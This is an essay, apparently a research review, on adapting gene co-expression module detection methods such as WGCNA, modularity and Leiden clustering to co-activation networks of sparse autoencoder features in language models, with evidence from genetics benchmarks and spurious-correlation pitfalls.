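How much an eigenfeature leaves out depends on the module. Blackwell, in *The Pattern Holds*, studied a language model fine-tuned on the writings of Marcus Aurelius and sorted 211 SAE features into five clusters by their co-activation. In one cluster of 11 features, the first principal component captured 86% of the variation. It captured far less in the large clusters, where a single score would have hidden most of the features' variation. A tight cluster also isn't necessarily influential. In a second model, fine-tuned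 on advertising copy, the first component of another 11-feature cluster captured 97% of the variation, but the largest effect Blackwell measured when patching that cluster was 0.008, compared with 0.65 for the most influential cluster of shared features in the same model. These are small experiments reported on a blog, but they give some reason not to treat a good eigenfeature as evidence of function.

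### Relating modules to a trait

The last step compares each module with a trait $T$ that is not in the table. A trait is anything the researcher has measured for each sample, such as body weight or disease status, and $\mathrm{cor}(E, T)$ measures how closely the module follows it.

Langfelder and Horvath demonstrate this with gene expression in the livers of female mice. They used the 3,600 most connected genes and found 18 modules. The eigengenes of three modules clearly correlated with body weight: one with 409 genes (correlation 0.59), one with 221 (0.51) and one with 91 (0.43). The 221-gene module contained unusually many genes for cell division, and the 91-gene module unusually many for making lipids. Testing modules instead of individual genes also reduces false positives. If none of the genes were related to weight, testing all 3,600 at the usual 5% level would still produce about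 180 false positives, whereas testing 18 eigengenes would produce about one.

Testing modules for association with a trait can reveal differences that comparing their membership does not. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes a comparison of people with and without schizophrenia. The two groups' modules contained mostly the same genes, but the activity of two modules, as measured by their eigengenes, was associated with the disease.

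None of this shows whether the activity of a mouse's liver genes affects its weight or its weight affects how active those genes are.

### Community detection

The network and the clustering algorithm can be chosen separately. *Detection of regulator genes and eQTLs in gene networks* (2015) points out that any clustering algorithm can in principle run on the topological overlaps. The main alternative to a tree is community detection, which defines a score for any division of the network and searches for a division that scores high.

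The best-known score is modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left(a_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right) \delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $2m$ is the sum of all the connectivities, and $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The term $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the connection strength expected between $i$ and $j$ if the links were random but every node kept its connectivity. Modularity is therefore high when modules contain more connection strength than expected by chance.

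Because that expectation depends on each node's own connectivity, modularity can give strange results for nodes with very little. In the four-feature network, keeping D separate from A, B and C scores −0.000002, while putting all four together scores exactly 0, the highest score available. D's links are very weak, but they all lead to the other three features. Four nodes are too few for a fair test of modularity, but a dictionary could contain thousands of features like D.

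The Constant Potts Model compares links with a fixed number instead:

$$H = \sum_c \left(e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c - 1)}{2}\right)$$

For each module $c$, $e_c$ is the total strength of its internal links and $n_c$ is its number of nodes. The score subtracts $\gamma$, the resolution parameter, for every pair of nodes inside a module. Merging two groups raises the score only if the average link between them is stronger than $\gamma$. In the example, D joins the others only if $\gamma$ is below 0.0007. Between 0.0007 and 0.262, the best division groups A, B and C and leaves D alone. Between 0.262 and 0.531, only A and B stay together, and above 0.531 every feature is on its own.

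The resolution parameter is therefore in the same units as the links, which explains the values Shilov and colleagues chose. Their links are z-scores that measure how much more often two neurons appear together among the most influential neurons than their individual frequencies predict. They discarded links below 8 and ran the method at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024.

A network usually has too many possible divisions to score them all. Four nodes can be divided in 15 ways, and 20 nodes in about 52 trillion. The Leiden algorithm, which Traag and colleagues published in 2019, can instead search for a division that scores highly on either measure. It starts with every node in its own module and moves nodes one at a time to whichever neighbouring module raises the score most. It then re-examines each module and may split it into better-connected parts. Finally, it treats each part as a single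 node and repeats the process until the score stops improving. The resulting division is good but not necessarily the best, and separate runs can produce different ones.

The choice between these approaches can greatly change the result on gene data. *Making Multi-Axis Gaussian Graphical Models Scalable to Millions of Cells* (2024) found 119 modules with Leiden in a set of 6,876 developing nerve cells, while a version of WGCNA for single cells found eight. This is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because the researchers set Leiden's resolution to produce at least 100 modules and built its network from conditional dependence (associations that remain after accounting for the other genes) instead of correlation. They think the difference between the networks probably caused the gap.

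A more informative comparison, in *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection* (2025), tested WGCNA against the Regularized Map Equation, a community-detection method designed for noisy data. WGCNA again produced a few large clusters. The largest contained all the genes from one of the other method's clusters plus 307 more, 220 of which the other method had treated as background. The researchers also repeated the analysis 100 times, keeping only 20% of the samples each time. The genes they compared stayed with their original partners 91% of the time under the Regularized Map Equation and 76% of the time under WGCNA.

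### Nodes that belong to several groups

Cutting a tree and running Leiden both produce a partition, in which each node belongs to at most one module. The review *Gene Co-Expression Network Tools and Databases for Crop Improvement* cites a finding that WGCNA outperforms other clustering methods at detecting non-overlapping modules. This helps only where the real groups don't overlap. A feature for French text might contribute to translation in one passage and to grammatical agreement in another, but a partition could assign it to only one of the two.

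Membership scores reduce this problem a little, because a feature can score highly on two eigenfeatures, but the partition still determines those eigenfeatures. Shilov and colleagues avoided the problem by pooling the communities from all six resolutions, so a neuron could appear in several of them.

Decomposition methods allow overlap from the start. Independent component analysis approximates the whole table as a product of two smaller ones:

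$$X \approx L\,S$$

If $X$ has $n$ features and $m$ samples, $L$ is an $n \times k$ matrix containing each feature's weight in each of $k$ components, and $S$ is a $k \times m$ matrix containing each component's activity in each sample. The method chooses components whose activities are as statistically independent as possible. A feature belongs to every component in which it has a large weight, so the French feature could belong to two.

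In exchange for this flexibility, the analyst has to choose $k$ and decide how large a weight counts as membership. The assumption that components are independent is also doubtful for text, because related subjects tend to appear together. For example, components for French grammar and French geography would often be active in the same documents.

Even so, there is a good argument for decomposition in language models. Researchers adopted SAEs, which are themselves a decomposition method, because single neurons take part in several unrelated concepts. Partitioning SAE features assumes that each feature belongs to only one module, but there is no obvious reason why modules wouldn't share features the way concepts share neurons.

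### What changes for features

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and one of 131,072 has about 8.6 billion. At eight bytes per number, a full correlation matrix takes about 2 gigabytes for the smaller dictionary and 137 for the larger. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the number of calculations in WGCNA grows with the cube of the number of features, so the larger dictionary requires 512 times as many calculations as the smaller one.

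Langfelder and Horvath's software can first sort the nodes into rough blocks and then run the full procedure within each block, which made 50,000 genes manageable on an ordinary computer in 2008. For 131,072 features in blocks of 7,000, this would reduce the work about 350-fold. But two features in different blocks can end up in the same module only if their whole modules merge. *Netboost* instead computes adjacencies only for a preselected set of pairs and sets the rest to zero. This seems well suited to dictionary features, because most of them are almost unrelated to one another.

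The zeros are a harder problem than the number of pairs. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, of which an average of 134, or about 0.1%, are active on each token. Correlations between the rarest features are fragile. If two features are each active on three tokens in a million and happen to share two of them, their correlation is 0.67.

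Sparsity also affects the choice between signed and unsigned networks. Two features that are each active on 0.25% of tokens, and never on the same one, have a correlation no lower than about −0.0025, so the signed formula has few strong negative correlations to separate out. The signed formula also gives every uncorrelated pair an adjacency of $0.5^{\beta}$, which is 0.016 at a power of 6. With 16,384 features, this would add about 256 to each feature's connectivity, far more than most features could get from their real neighbours. Raising the power to 12 would reduce this to about 4. The unsigned formula avoids the problem because it gives uncorrelated pairs an adjacency of zero.

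Geneticists who work with single cells reduce the number of zeros in their data before they build a network. *A multi-stage soft computing framework for complex disease modelling and decision support* reports a single-cell study of liver cirrhosis that kept only genes active in at least 5% of cells and pooled groups of cells into "metacells". A 5% rule would remove nearly every feature in a dictionary. Pooling is more practical, since an analyst can add up a feature's activity over a passage, but the network would then show which features are active in the same passage rather than on the same token.

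Without such steps, the grey bin will most likely be enormous. *Exploring brain transcriptomic patterns* (2016), a study of 16,906 genes in 105 brain regions, grouped the genes into three clusters by a different method, then tried WGCNA for comparison. WGCNA left most of the genes in one of those clusters unassigned because their expression was too sparse. Most genes also ended up in grey when Tran and colleagues analysed a large collection of samples from 107 separate experiments, and a collection of web text is at least as mixed.

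A trait for a language model could be any label on a token or document. It might describe the input, such as its language or whether it contains code, or the model's behaviour, such as whether it answered correctly or refused a request. An eigenfeature's correlation with a property of the input helps identify what triggers the module. Correlation with behaviour can mislead about a module's function, in the same way as the mice's weight. Requests about weapons activate features for weapons and also lead to refusals, so a module that only recognised weapons would correlate with refusal even if it had no part in the decision.

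### Related methods in language models

No published study appears to have run the full WGCNA procedure on language-model features, but several have used parts of it or replaced parts with other methods.

The closest work is Deng and Jin's *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*. They used transcoders with 16,384 features for each MLP layer of two small Gemma 3 models, and built a co-activation network for each layer from a million tokens of web text. They divided the networks into communities with the Leiden algorithm instead of a clustering tree, and report that the communities have interpretable themes. They mainly wanted to compare the networks with those of the brain's cortex, and found similar overall properties, including modular communities and hubs.

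Other researchers have focused on which links to trust. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* kept only links that recurred across repeated samples of text more consistently than links in randomised trials. This left 57,047 links, about one in every 150,000 possible pairs and fewer than one per feature on average. The modules looked linguistically coherent in these small trials. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* linked features by conditional dependence instead of correlation. The resulting networks were sparse, modular and stable across resamples of the data.

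Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) borrow most explicitly from genetics in *Embryology of a Language Model*, where they cite Zhang and Horvath and apply the principle of guilt by association to neural networks. They treat pieces of text as the cells and attention heads as the genes. In place of expression, they measure how changes to a head's weights relate to the model's error on each token. Their model has only 16 heads and three million parameters. They used the measurements to draw a two-dimensional map of the tokens, not to divide the network into modules.

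The evidence for WGCNA's distinctive steps, the soft threshold and topological overlap, therefore comes from genes. Nobody has shown that these steps find better groups of features than a plain co-activation count followed by Leiden. Testing this would take fairly little extra work, because a researcher could run both methods on the same recorded activations and compare their modules with the same ablations.

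## How well modules recover known biology

Biologists have identified some of the correct gene groups by other means, so module detection can be checked against them, a test that language-model features don't allow. A transcription factor is a protein that switches genes on or off, and laboratory experiments can show which genes it controls. A good method should be able to group genes controlled by the same transcription factor using expression data alone.

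### Known gene regulation

Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018), in *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, ran 42 methods on nine datasets: two from the bacterium *E. coli*, two from yeast, three from humans and two simulated from known networks. For all but the human data, they derived the correct modules from maps of gene regulation, defining a module in three ways: genes that share at least one regulator, genes that have exactly the same regulators, or genes that are densely connected in the map.

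They combined four scores. One of them, relevance, pairs each detected module with the known module it most resembles:

$$\text{Relevance} = \frac{1}{|M'|}\sum_{m' \in M'} \max_{m \in M} \frac{|m' \cap m|}{|m' \cup m|}$$

$M'$ is the set of detected modules and $M$ the set of known ones. A detected module of 40 genes that contains all 20 genes of a known module scores 20/40, or 0.5. Another score, recovery, swaps $M$ and $M'$, so it falls when a known module has no good match. Saelens and colleagues divided each score by the average for 500 shuffled versions of the known modules, so a result of 1 is no better than chance. They also tuned each method on one dataset and tested it on another, so that no method could benefit from settings fitted to the test data.

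Decomposition methods did best, and the top performers were all versions of independent component analysis. Clustering methods, which include WGCNA, were weaker, but none of the other three families did better than clustering. Decomposition kept its lead even when the known modules did not overlap, so its ability to put a gene in several modules cannot fully explain that lead. Saelens and colleagues suggest that it also benefits from detecting genes that vary together in only some samples. Language model features could easily behave this way, for example by activating together only in legal documents.

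Independent component analysis lost much of its advantage when there were few samples, which should matter little for language models because text is plentiful. Choosing its settings is a more serious problem. When Saelens and colleagues chose them by how tight and well separated the modules were, decomposition usually did worse than with random settings. Choosing settings using the known functions of genes worked well, but language model features have no comparable record. Gene expression data also contain far fewer zeros than feature activations, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to language models.

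WGCNA was one of five clustering methods that outperformed the others on most datasets. Its results depended relatively little on tuning, but added noise degraded them more than it did the results of most other methods. *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection* found a similar weakness when it compared WGCNA with the Regularized Map Equation. The two methods' clusters were about equally reproducible with 80% of the samples, but WGCNA's became less reproducible than the other method's as the number of samples fell.

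On the human data, no method did better than chance, and some did worse. Saelens and colleagues blamed false positives in the human regulatory map and switched to a score that checks whether each regulator's targets are concentrated in some module. They may well be right about the map, but bad modules would also produce low scores. Even in the better-studied organisms, slightly more than half of the genes were in no known module, and the researchers left them out of the scoring.

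The detected modules were also more strongly co-expressed than the known ones. An algorithm that searches for strongly co-expressed groups can find groups with stronger co-expression than real regulation produces, so strong co-expression is poor evidence that a module is correct.

### Disease genetics

*Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues, 2019) describes the DREAM challenge, a competition that did not need a list of correct modules. The organisers gave teams six human gene networks with the gene names removed. One was a co-expression network from 19,019 tissue samples, and the others recorded protein interactions, signalling and other relationships. The teams had to find non-overlapping modules of 3 to 100 genes.

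The organisers scored the modules using 180 genome-wide association studies, which search many people's DNA for variants linked to a disease or a trait such as height. A module counted as a success if its genes were more strongly linked to at least one trait than the other genes in the network, after correction for the number of tests. A method's score was its number of successful modules across the six networks. Teams could see their results on 76 of the studies while they worked, but the final ranking used the other 104.

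This design is strong because the genetic studies used completely different data from the networks. Choobdar and colleagues point out that this independence can be hard to guarantee with databases of gene functions, whose entries may come from the same kinds of data as the network under test. But the score doesn't measure what share of a method's modules is correct, because a real module might have no link to the traits studied.

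Five of the 42 single-network methods scored between 55 and 60, and none of the others scored above 50. The top five used quite different approaches:

| Rank | Approach |
|---|---|
| 1 | Measured distances between genes by diffusion through the network, then clustered them |
| 2 | Maximised modularity, with an extra setting for module size |
| 3 | Simulated random walks and balanced the sizes of the modules |
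| 4 | Maximised modularity with the Louvain algorithm, the predecessor of Leiden |
| 5 | Grew modules outwards from seed genes |

Several of the top teams discarded weak links first, but the winner did not. Neither the number of modules nor their average size predicted success, although submissions ranged from 16 to 1,552 modules per network. Modularity correlated only 0.45 with the challenge score, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in score between methods. Only 46% of the successful modules had a similar counterpart from another method on the same network, so anyone who runs a single algorithm will probably miss many good modules.

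A correct grouping can add to what population studies find. One successful module, which combined the results of many teams, contained 25 genes and was linked to height. A separate study published after the challenge found height-related variants in 28% of these genes, far more than chance would predict. The module also included *BMP1*, which the population studies had not linked to height, although mutations in it cause a brittle-bone disease that involves short stature.

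WGCNA "did not perform competitively" in the challenge. Choobdar and colleagues think this is probably because it uses hierarchical clustering, which wasn't designed for networks. Topological overlap seems less likely to be the cause, since the fifth-placed team also used it. WGCNA did better in the comparison by Saelens and colleagues, but the two tests measured different things. The challenge supplied finished networks, limited modules to 100 genes and scored them on links to disease instead of shared regulation. Densely connected groups, functional groups and disease-related groups generally overlap only in part, according to the review *From protein-protein interactions to protein co-expression networks*. For features, the challenge gives a modest reason to prefer community detection to hierarchical clustering, and a stronger reason to try several methods.

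### Dictionary features in single-cell models

Neither of these evaluations involved a neural network's features. Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* is the closest biological test of the method as interpretability researchers use it. It studied two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on the gene expression of at least 30 million cells. A token in these models is one gene in one cell.

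Kendiukhov trained a dictionary for every layer of both models and linked features by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features are active together with how often they would be if they were independent. Leiden clustering then grouped the features into 141 modules in Geneformer and 76 across scGPT's 12 layers. Each of the six modules in Geneformer's first layer had a recognisable theme, such as protein production or cell structure.

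These themes are weaker evidence than they appear. Kendiukhov labelled each feature by looking up the 20 genes on which it was most active. Each token is a gene, so features that co-activate are active on the same genes. Their top genes, and therefore their labels, will tend to overlap. This labelling method therefore almost guarantees some thematic agreement within modules.

The modules were also very large. Those in Geneformer averaged about 576 features and together covered 96.0% to 99.5% of the active features in each layer. Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of the unlabelled features in the layers checked shared a module with labelled ones, but concedes that this "may be nearly unavoidable" with so few modules.

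Kendiukhov used shuffled data to decide which links to keep, but does not report comparing the resulting modules with those in a randomised network. The paper asserts that random co-activation would give an undifferentiated graph. This claim needed testing, because Leiden can also divide a random graph into modules.

The paper's main negative result comes from an experiment in which biologists had reduced the expression of one gene at a time in a leukaemia cell line. Kendiukhov ran cells from 100 of these knockdowns through Geneformer and found that the activity of at least one layer 11 feature changed in 92 of them. Of the 48 knockdowns of transcription factors with known targets, only 3 changed features associated with those targets. With a dictionary trained on cells from several tissues, the number rose to 5, but these included none of the original 3.

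The paper gives no chance rate for this test. At the usual 5% level, two or three of 48 transcription factors would pass by chance, and the factors that passed changed completely between dictionaries, which suggests that chance played a part. But the test could also have missed real knowledge, because fewer than three features responded to each knockdown on average and the database of known targets is incomplete.

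Kendiukhov ran this test on features, not modules. The study didn't switch off any module, run the knockdown test on scGPT, or check whether a transcription factor's targets fall into the same module. The result is therefore indirect evidence that a model's features can form groups with coherent themes while encoding little about which genes control which.

It also leaves open whether the modules are functional units, because a functional unit plays a role in the *model's* computation. Geneformer could have well-defined parts that predict gene expression from correlations without representing gene regulation. There is some evidence that single features play such a role. When Kendiukhov removed 50 labelled features one at a time, removing the median feature changed predictions for its associated genes 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, although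 that experiment had to use the same artificial expression level for every gene.

A follow-up, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), compares co-activation with the effects of ablation directly. Kendiukhov removed 120 Geneformer features, one at a time, and recorded which features in later layers changed. Between 91% and 95% of the affected features also had co-activation links to the earlier layer, and the paper concludes that each method validates the other. But nearly every feature in those later layers had such a link, as the number of active features in the original dictionaries shows:

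| Layers compared | Co-activation link, all active features | Co-activation link, features affected by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 and 11 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 and 17 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The overlap is what one would expect if ablation had affected features at random, so it doesn't support the idea that co-activation identifies causal connections. A comparison of the strongest links might have supported it. Predictions about real genes did little better, giving the correct direction of change 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 36 of the 599 genes tested, the predicted targets included unusually many genes that responded, when about 30 would be expected to by chance.

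*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) comes closest to testing groups of features. Kendiukhov removed features three at a time. For seven trios from the same biological pathway, the combined effect averaged 59% of the sum of the separate effects, so the features were partly redundant. A trio that mixed DNA repair with cell division gave a similar figure, 56%, so this redundancy is not clear evidence of a shared function. However, one mixed trio is a weak control, especially as the two processes are closely related. Kendiukhov also chose the trios by their features' labels rather than by module.

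### Substitutes for an answer key in language

Language models have no equivalent of a regulatory map. Nobody has independently established which features of a large model work together, and laboratories cannot build up a shared record as they have for genes, because each feature belongs to one dictionary. Linguists have catalogued grammar and word meanings, but a model's processing need not be divided into the same categories.

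Feature descriptions are not an independent answer key. They have the same weakness as Kendiukhov's gene labels, because features that co-activate share many of the texts behind their descriptions. Modules from another algorithm are not an independent key either. *C3P* (2026), a study of bacterial gene regulation, uses modules from independent component analysis as indicators of shared regulation because direct experiments are feasible in only a handful of species. It cautions that an individual module has no inherent regulatory meaning. In well-studied bacteria, researchers can at least compare such modules with known regulation.

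Researchers could instead train a small model on an artificial task with known parts and see whether co-activation recovers them. Geneticists already do something similar with simulated data. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses simulated data because real experiments often lack a known regulatory network. However, success may not transfer. Saelens and colleagues found that the best settings for simulated data were usually very different from those for real data.

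For a full-sized model, the DREAM challenge seems the best design to copy, with ablation results in place of disease genetics. Researchers would build modules from co-activation alone, then count those whose removal damages some behaviour more than removing random groups of the same size and similar activity. They would test only behaviours that nobody had consulted when choosing the settings. A few well-studied mechanisms, such as the six neurons that promote vowels after "an", could serve as additional checks, but they cover far too little of a model to show how many of its modules are wrong.

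## Measuring co-activation and avoiding spurious correlation

To build modules from co-activation alone, an analyst must first measure how strongly each pair of features co-activates. Because most features are inactive on nearly every token, different formulas for this can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. The choice of text matters as much as the formula, because a corpus that mixes different kinds of writing can produce a strong association between two unrelated features.

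### Four measures that disagree

Pearson correlation uses the features' strengths. If $x_{it}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$ and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average, then

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (x_{it} - \bar{x}_i)(x_{jt} - \bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{it} - \bar{x}_i)^2 \, \sum_t (x_{jt} - \bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

The other three measures use only whether each feature is active. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the two densities, and $p_{ij}$ the fraction of tokens on which both features are active:

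Phi coefficient: $\dfrac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$

Jaccard similarity: $\dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i + p_j - p_{ij}}$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI): $\log_2 \dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i p_j}$

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of two series of ones and zeros. Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is, so shared inactivity doesn't affect it. PMI, which Kendiukhov used on Geneformer, is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the features coincide twice as often relative to chance.

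| Densities | Relationship | Phi | Jaccard | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Independent | 0 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Always active together | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | Rare one active only when the common one is | 0.09 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | Always active together | 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | Never active together | −0.01 | 0 | −∞ |

The third row might describe a feature for one programming construct and a feature for code in general. The rare feature is never active without the common one, yet phi is only 0.09, the highest value these densities allow. WGCNA's soft threshold would then reduce the link to almost zero, since 0.09 to the power of 6 is less than one in a million. Jaccard similarity is even less helpful, scoring this pair below the two unrelated features in the first row. PMI detects the relationship, but it gives the same 3.3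 bits to two common features that are always active together.

PMI exaggerates rare coincidences. Suppose two features are each active on three tokens in a sample of a million, and they share one of those tokens. Their PMI is 16.8 bits, higher than any value in the table, because of that one shared token. If all 16,384 features in a dictionary were that rare and independent, about 1,200 pairs would share a token by chance.

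Phi barely detects mutual exclusion, as the −0.01 in the last row shows. The raw counts are much more informative. In a million tokens, independent features of density 0.01 would coincide about 100 times, so a count of zero is overwhelming evidence that they exclude each other. In 10,000 tokens they would coincide about once, and a count of zero would occur by chance 37% of the time. Linking detectors that are active together less often than expected by chance, as Bhalla and colleagues propose, therefore requires a large sample and a measure other than phi.

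Small samples can also make the correlation far too high. Suppose two features are each active once in a ten-token prompt, on the same token. Both are zero on the other nine tokens, so one series is a multiple of the other and their Pearson correlation is exactly 1, whatever their strengths. If 200 features were each active on one random token of that prompt, about 1,990 of their 19,900 pairs would have a correlation of 1 by chance. This is a concern for Deng and colleagues, who used a correlation cut-off of 0.9 on activations from "just a handful of prompts".

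### A corpus of code and prose

More text solves the problem of small samples, but it can introduce a different one. Suppose half of a corpus is computer code and half is prose. Two features are each active on a random 10% of the code tokens, independently of each other, and never on prose. Each has an overall density of 0.05, and both are active on 0.005 of all tokens, so

$$\phi = \frac{0.005 - 0.05^2}{0.05 \times 0.95} = 0.053$$

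Within the code alone, phi is 0. With blocks of 256 tokens, the chance that a block of code lacks a given feature is $0.9^{256}$, or about two in a trillion. Practically every block of code contains both features and no block of prose contains either, so phi is almost exactly 1.

Ten per cent is a high density for a feature, so the right-hand column below repeats the calculation for features active on 0.5% of code tokens. Their overall density of 0.25% matches the average in the Gemma 2 dictionary that Li and colleagues studied.

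| What the analyst counts | Phi, active on 10% of code tokens | Phi, active on 0.5% of code tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.053 | 0.0025 |
| Code tokens only | 0 | 0 |
| All 256-token blocks | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Blocks of code only | 0 | 0 |

PMI computed over the whole corpus is exactly 1 bit in both columns, for tokens and blocks. It doesn't grow with window size, but it still misrepresents the relationship within code.

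The general rule is that the covariance of two features, which is the numerator of their correlation, has two parts. If $T$ is the type of text, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j \mid T)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid T],\ \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid T]\big)$$

The first part is the average association within each type of text. The second arises because both features are more common in some types than in others. In the example, all of the association comes from the second part.

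The second part can outweigh a strong relationship in the opposite direction. If the two features were each active on 10% of code tokens but never on the same one, as might be true of detectors for opening and closing brackets, phi would be −0.11 within code and still almost exactly 1 over blocks. The block figure is useful for finding features that turn up in the same documents, but it is a poor guide to which features the model combines.

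### The code and mathematics lobe

Li and colleagues found their "lobes" under conditions much like these. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection that includes code, mathematics, scientific papers, chat logs and parliamentary proceedings. They split up to 1,024 tokens from each document into blocks of 256, and counted a feature as active in a block if its strength exceeded 1 anywhere in that block. They then converted the co-occurrence counts into a similarity score for each pair of features and applied spectral clustering, which divides a network into however many groups the analyst chooses.

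With two groups, the features split into roughly equal halves, one for code and mathematics and one for English. With three groups, the English half mostly divided into features for short messages and dialogue and features for long scientific papers. To label the groups, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents and recorded which group had the largest share of its features active in each block.

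"The Geometry of Concepts" compared five similarity scores: phi, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and simple matching. Dice ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides the joint count by the count of the rarer feature, so it would give a score of 1 to a pair with densities of 0.001 and 0.1 if the rarer feature fired only when the other did. Simple matching counts shared inactivity as agreement, which would make it almost useless on single tokens, where most features are inactive. All five scores recovered the code and mathematics lobe. The paper measured co-activation over blocks of 256 tokens, which helps to explain why even simple matching worked. A feature that is active on 0.25% of tokens, scattered at random, would appear in 47% of blocks, so the data are no longer mostly zeros.

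The researchers also tested whether features in the same lobe have similar directions. In one test, they clustered the features again by decoder direction and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for randomly shuffled labels. In the other test, the direction-based classifier described earlier beat its random-direction control by 74 standard deviations on features it hadn't trained on. Phi gave the closest match in both tests.

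These results show that lobes and directions are related. The huge numbers of standard deviations reflect how certain this is, given thousands of features to compare, not how closely lobes and directions correspond. Phi's success is a reason to prefer it only for predicting directions, since nobody knows which features truly belong together.

Neither test holds the type of document fixed. The two independent features in the code-and-prose example would fall into the same lobe, and if the model represents code with a particular direction, they might well have similar decoder directions too. The lobes are therefore good evidence that Gemma 2 represents code and mathematics differently from ordinary English, but not that the features in a lobe work together. Li and colleagues did not ablate any of the features, and they say they have not explained why the structure forms. A useful follow-up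 would be to cluster the features again using only the code, to see what structure remains without the difference between code and English.

### Four precedents from genetics

Geneticists have run into the same difficulties and measured how much damage they do.

| Cause of spurious correlation in gene data | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Batches of samples with shared technical quirks | Documents from one source with shared formatting or standard wording |
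| Tissue samples that mix several types of cell | Blocks or corpora that mix several types of text |
| Measurements that must add up to a fixed total | Dictionaries that allow a fixed number of active features per token |
| Higher correlations between highly expressed genes | Limits on each measure that depend on density |

Batch effects arise when laboratories process some samples together and those samples share a technical quirk. Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, studied the 5,000 most variable genes in each of eight human tissues, and counted a link as correct if the two genes shared a pathway. They removed the largest principal components from the data before building the network, reasoning that each gene should have real links to only a few others, so variation shared by thousands of genes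 is probably an artefact. Removing these components reduced false links in most tissues, though only moderately in the lung. Correcting for a single known technical variable, such as RNA quality, barely helped. Removing the components didn't recover more true links, and it left more genes in WGCNA's grey bin.

Parsana and colleagues warn that their method may remove real signal when the samples differ greatly, as cancerous and normal tissue do. Code and prose probably differ at least as much. In a mixed corpus, the largest principal component of the feature activations could well reflect the difference between the two, and removing it might also remove some activity from units the model uses only for code. It seems safer to build a separate network for each type of text and compare the networks.

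Mixed cell types are the closest match to the code-and-prose example. Brain tissue contains neurons and several kinds of supporting cell, in proportions that vary between samples. Two genes that are active only in neurons will rise and fall together across samples even if nothing coordinates them within a neuron. *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis* (Farahbod and Pavlidis, 2020) estimated this effect by predicting each gene's level from marker genes, which indicate how much of each cell type a sample contains. For the median gene, the markers explained 68% of the variation. In measurements from single nuclei of one cell type, where the effect should disappear, they explained 4% on average. Clusters rich in marker genes contained 49% of the links in the tissue network.

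The mixture also hid real relationships. Farahbod and Pavlidis identified 7,678 gene pairs that were linked in at least ten types of neuron. In the tissue data, only 32% of these pairs were among the top 5% of correlations, and 37% were below the median. Correcting for cell types separated two groups of genes that the tissue data had blurred together, but it did not significantly improve the network's overall agreement with single-cell data. *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks* shows the correction working perfectly in a simulation with two cell types and known proportions, but correcting real tissue data is harder because researchers must estimate the proportions.

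A block of text resembles a tissue sample, but language model researchers have an advantage because they can examine its tokens one by one and know which document each came from. However, finding the same clusters repeatedly offers little protection against spurious correlation. Farahbod and Pavlidis argue that clusters recur so reliably across brain studies largely because cell types have fixed patterns of expression. A code lobe would recur for much the same reason in any large collection that mixed code with prose.

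When measurements are shares of a fixed total, arithmetic alone creates correlations between them, because if one part takes a larger share, at least one other must take a smaller one. *Counts*, a 2020 paper on this kind of data, traces the warning about this to Karl Pearson in 1897. *Proportionality* (Lovell, Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect with 3,031 yeast RNAs, measured at 16 times after the cells lost a key nutrient. Total RNA fell so much in the first three hours that 1,399 RNAs became scarcer while their share of the total rose. Correlations between shares were unrelated to correlations between actual amounts, and for one pair of RNAs the two were almost exactly opposite.

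An SAE that keeps only the $K$ largest strengths at each token has a similar constraint, because one feature can become active only if another becomes inactive. The average effect is tiny. If $n$ features have equal densities and exactly $K$ are active on every token, the mean correlation between them is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.00006 for a dictionary of 16,384. The effect could be much larger among features that are often close to the cut-off. If the last five places on each of a set of tokens always go to five of the same ten features, with equal chances, the mean correlation between those ten on those tokens is −0.11.

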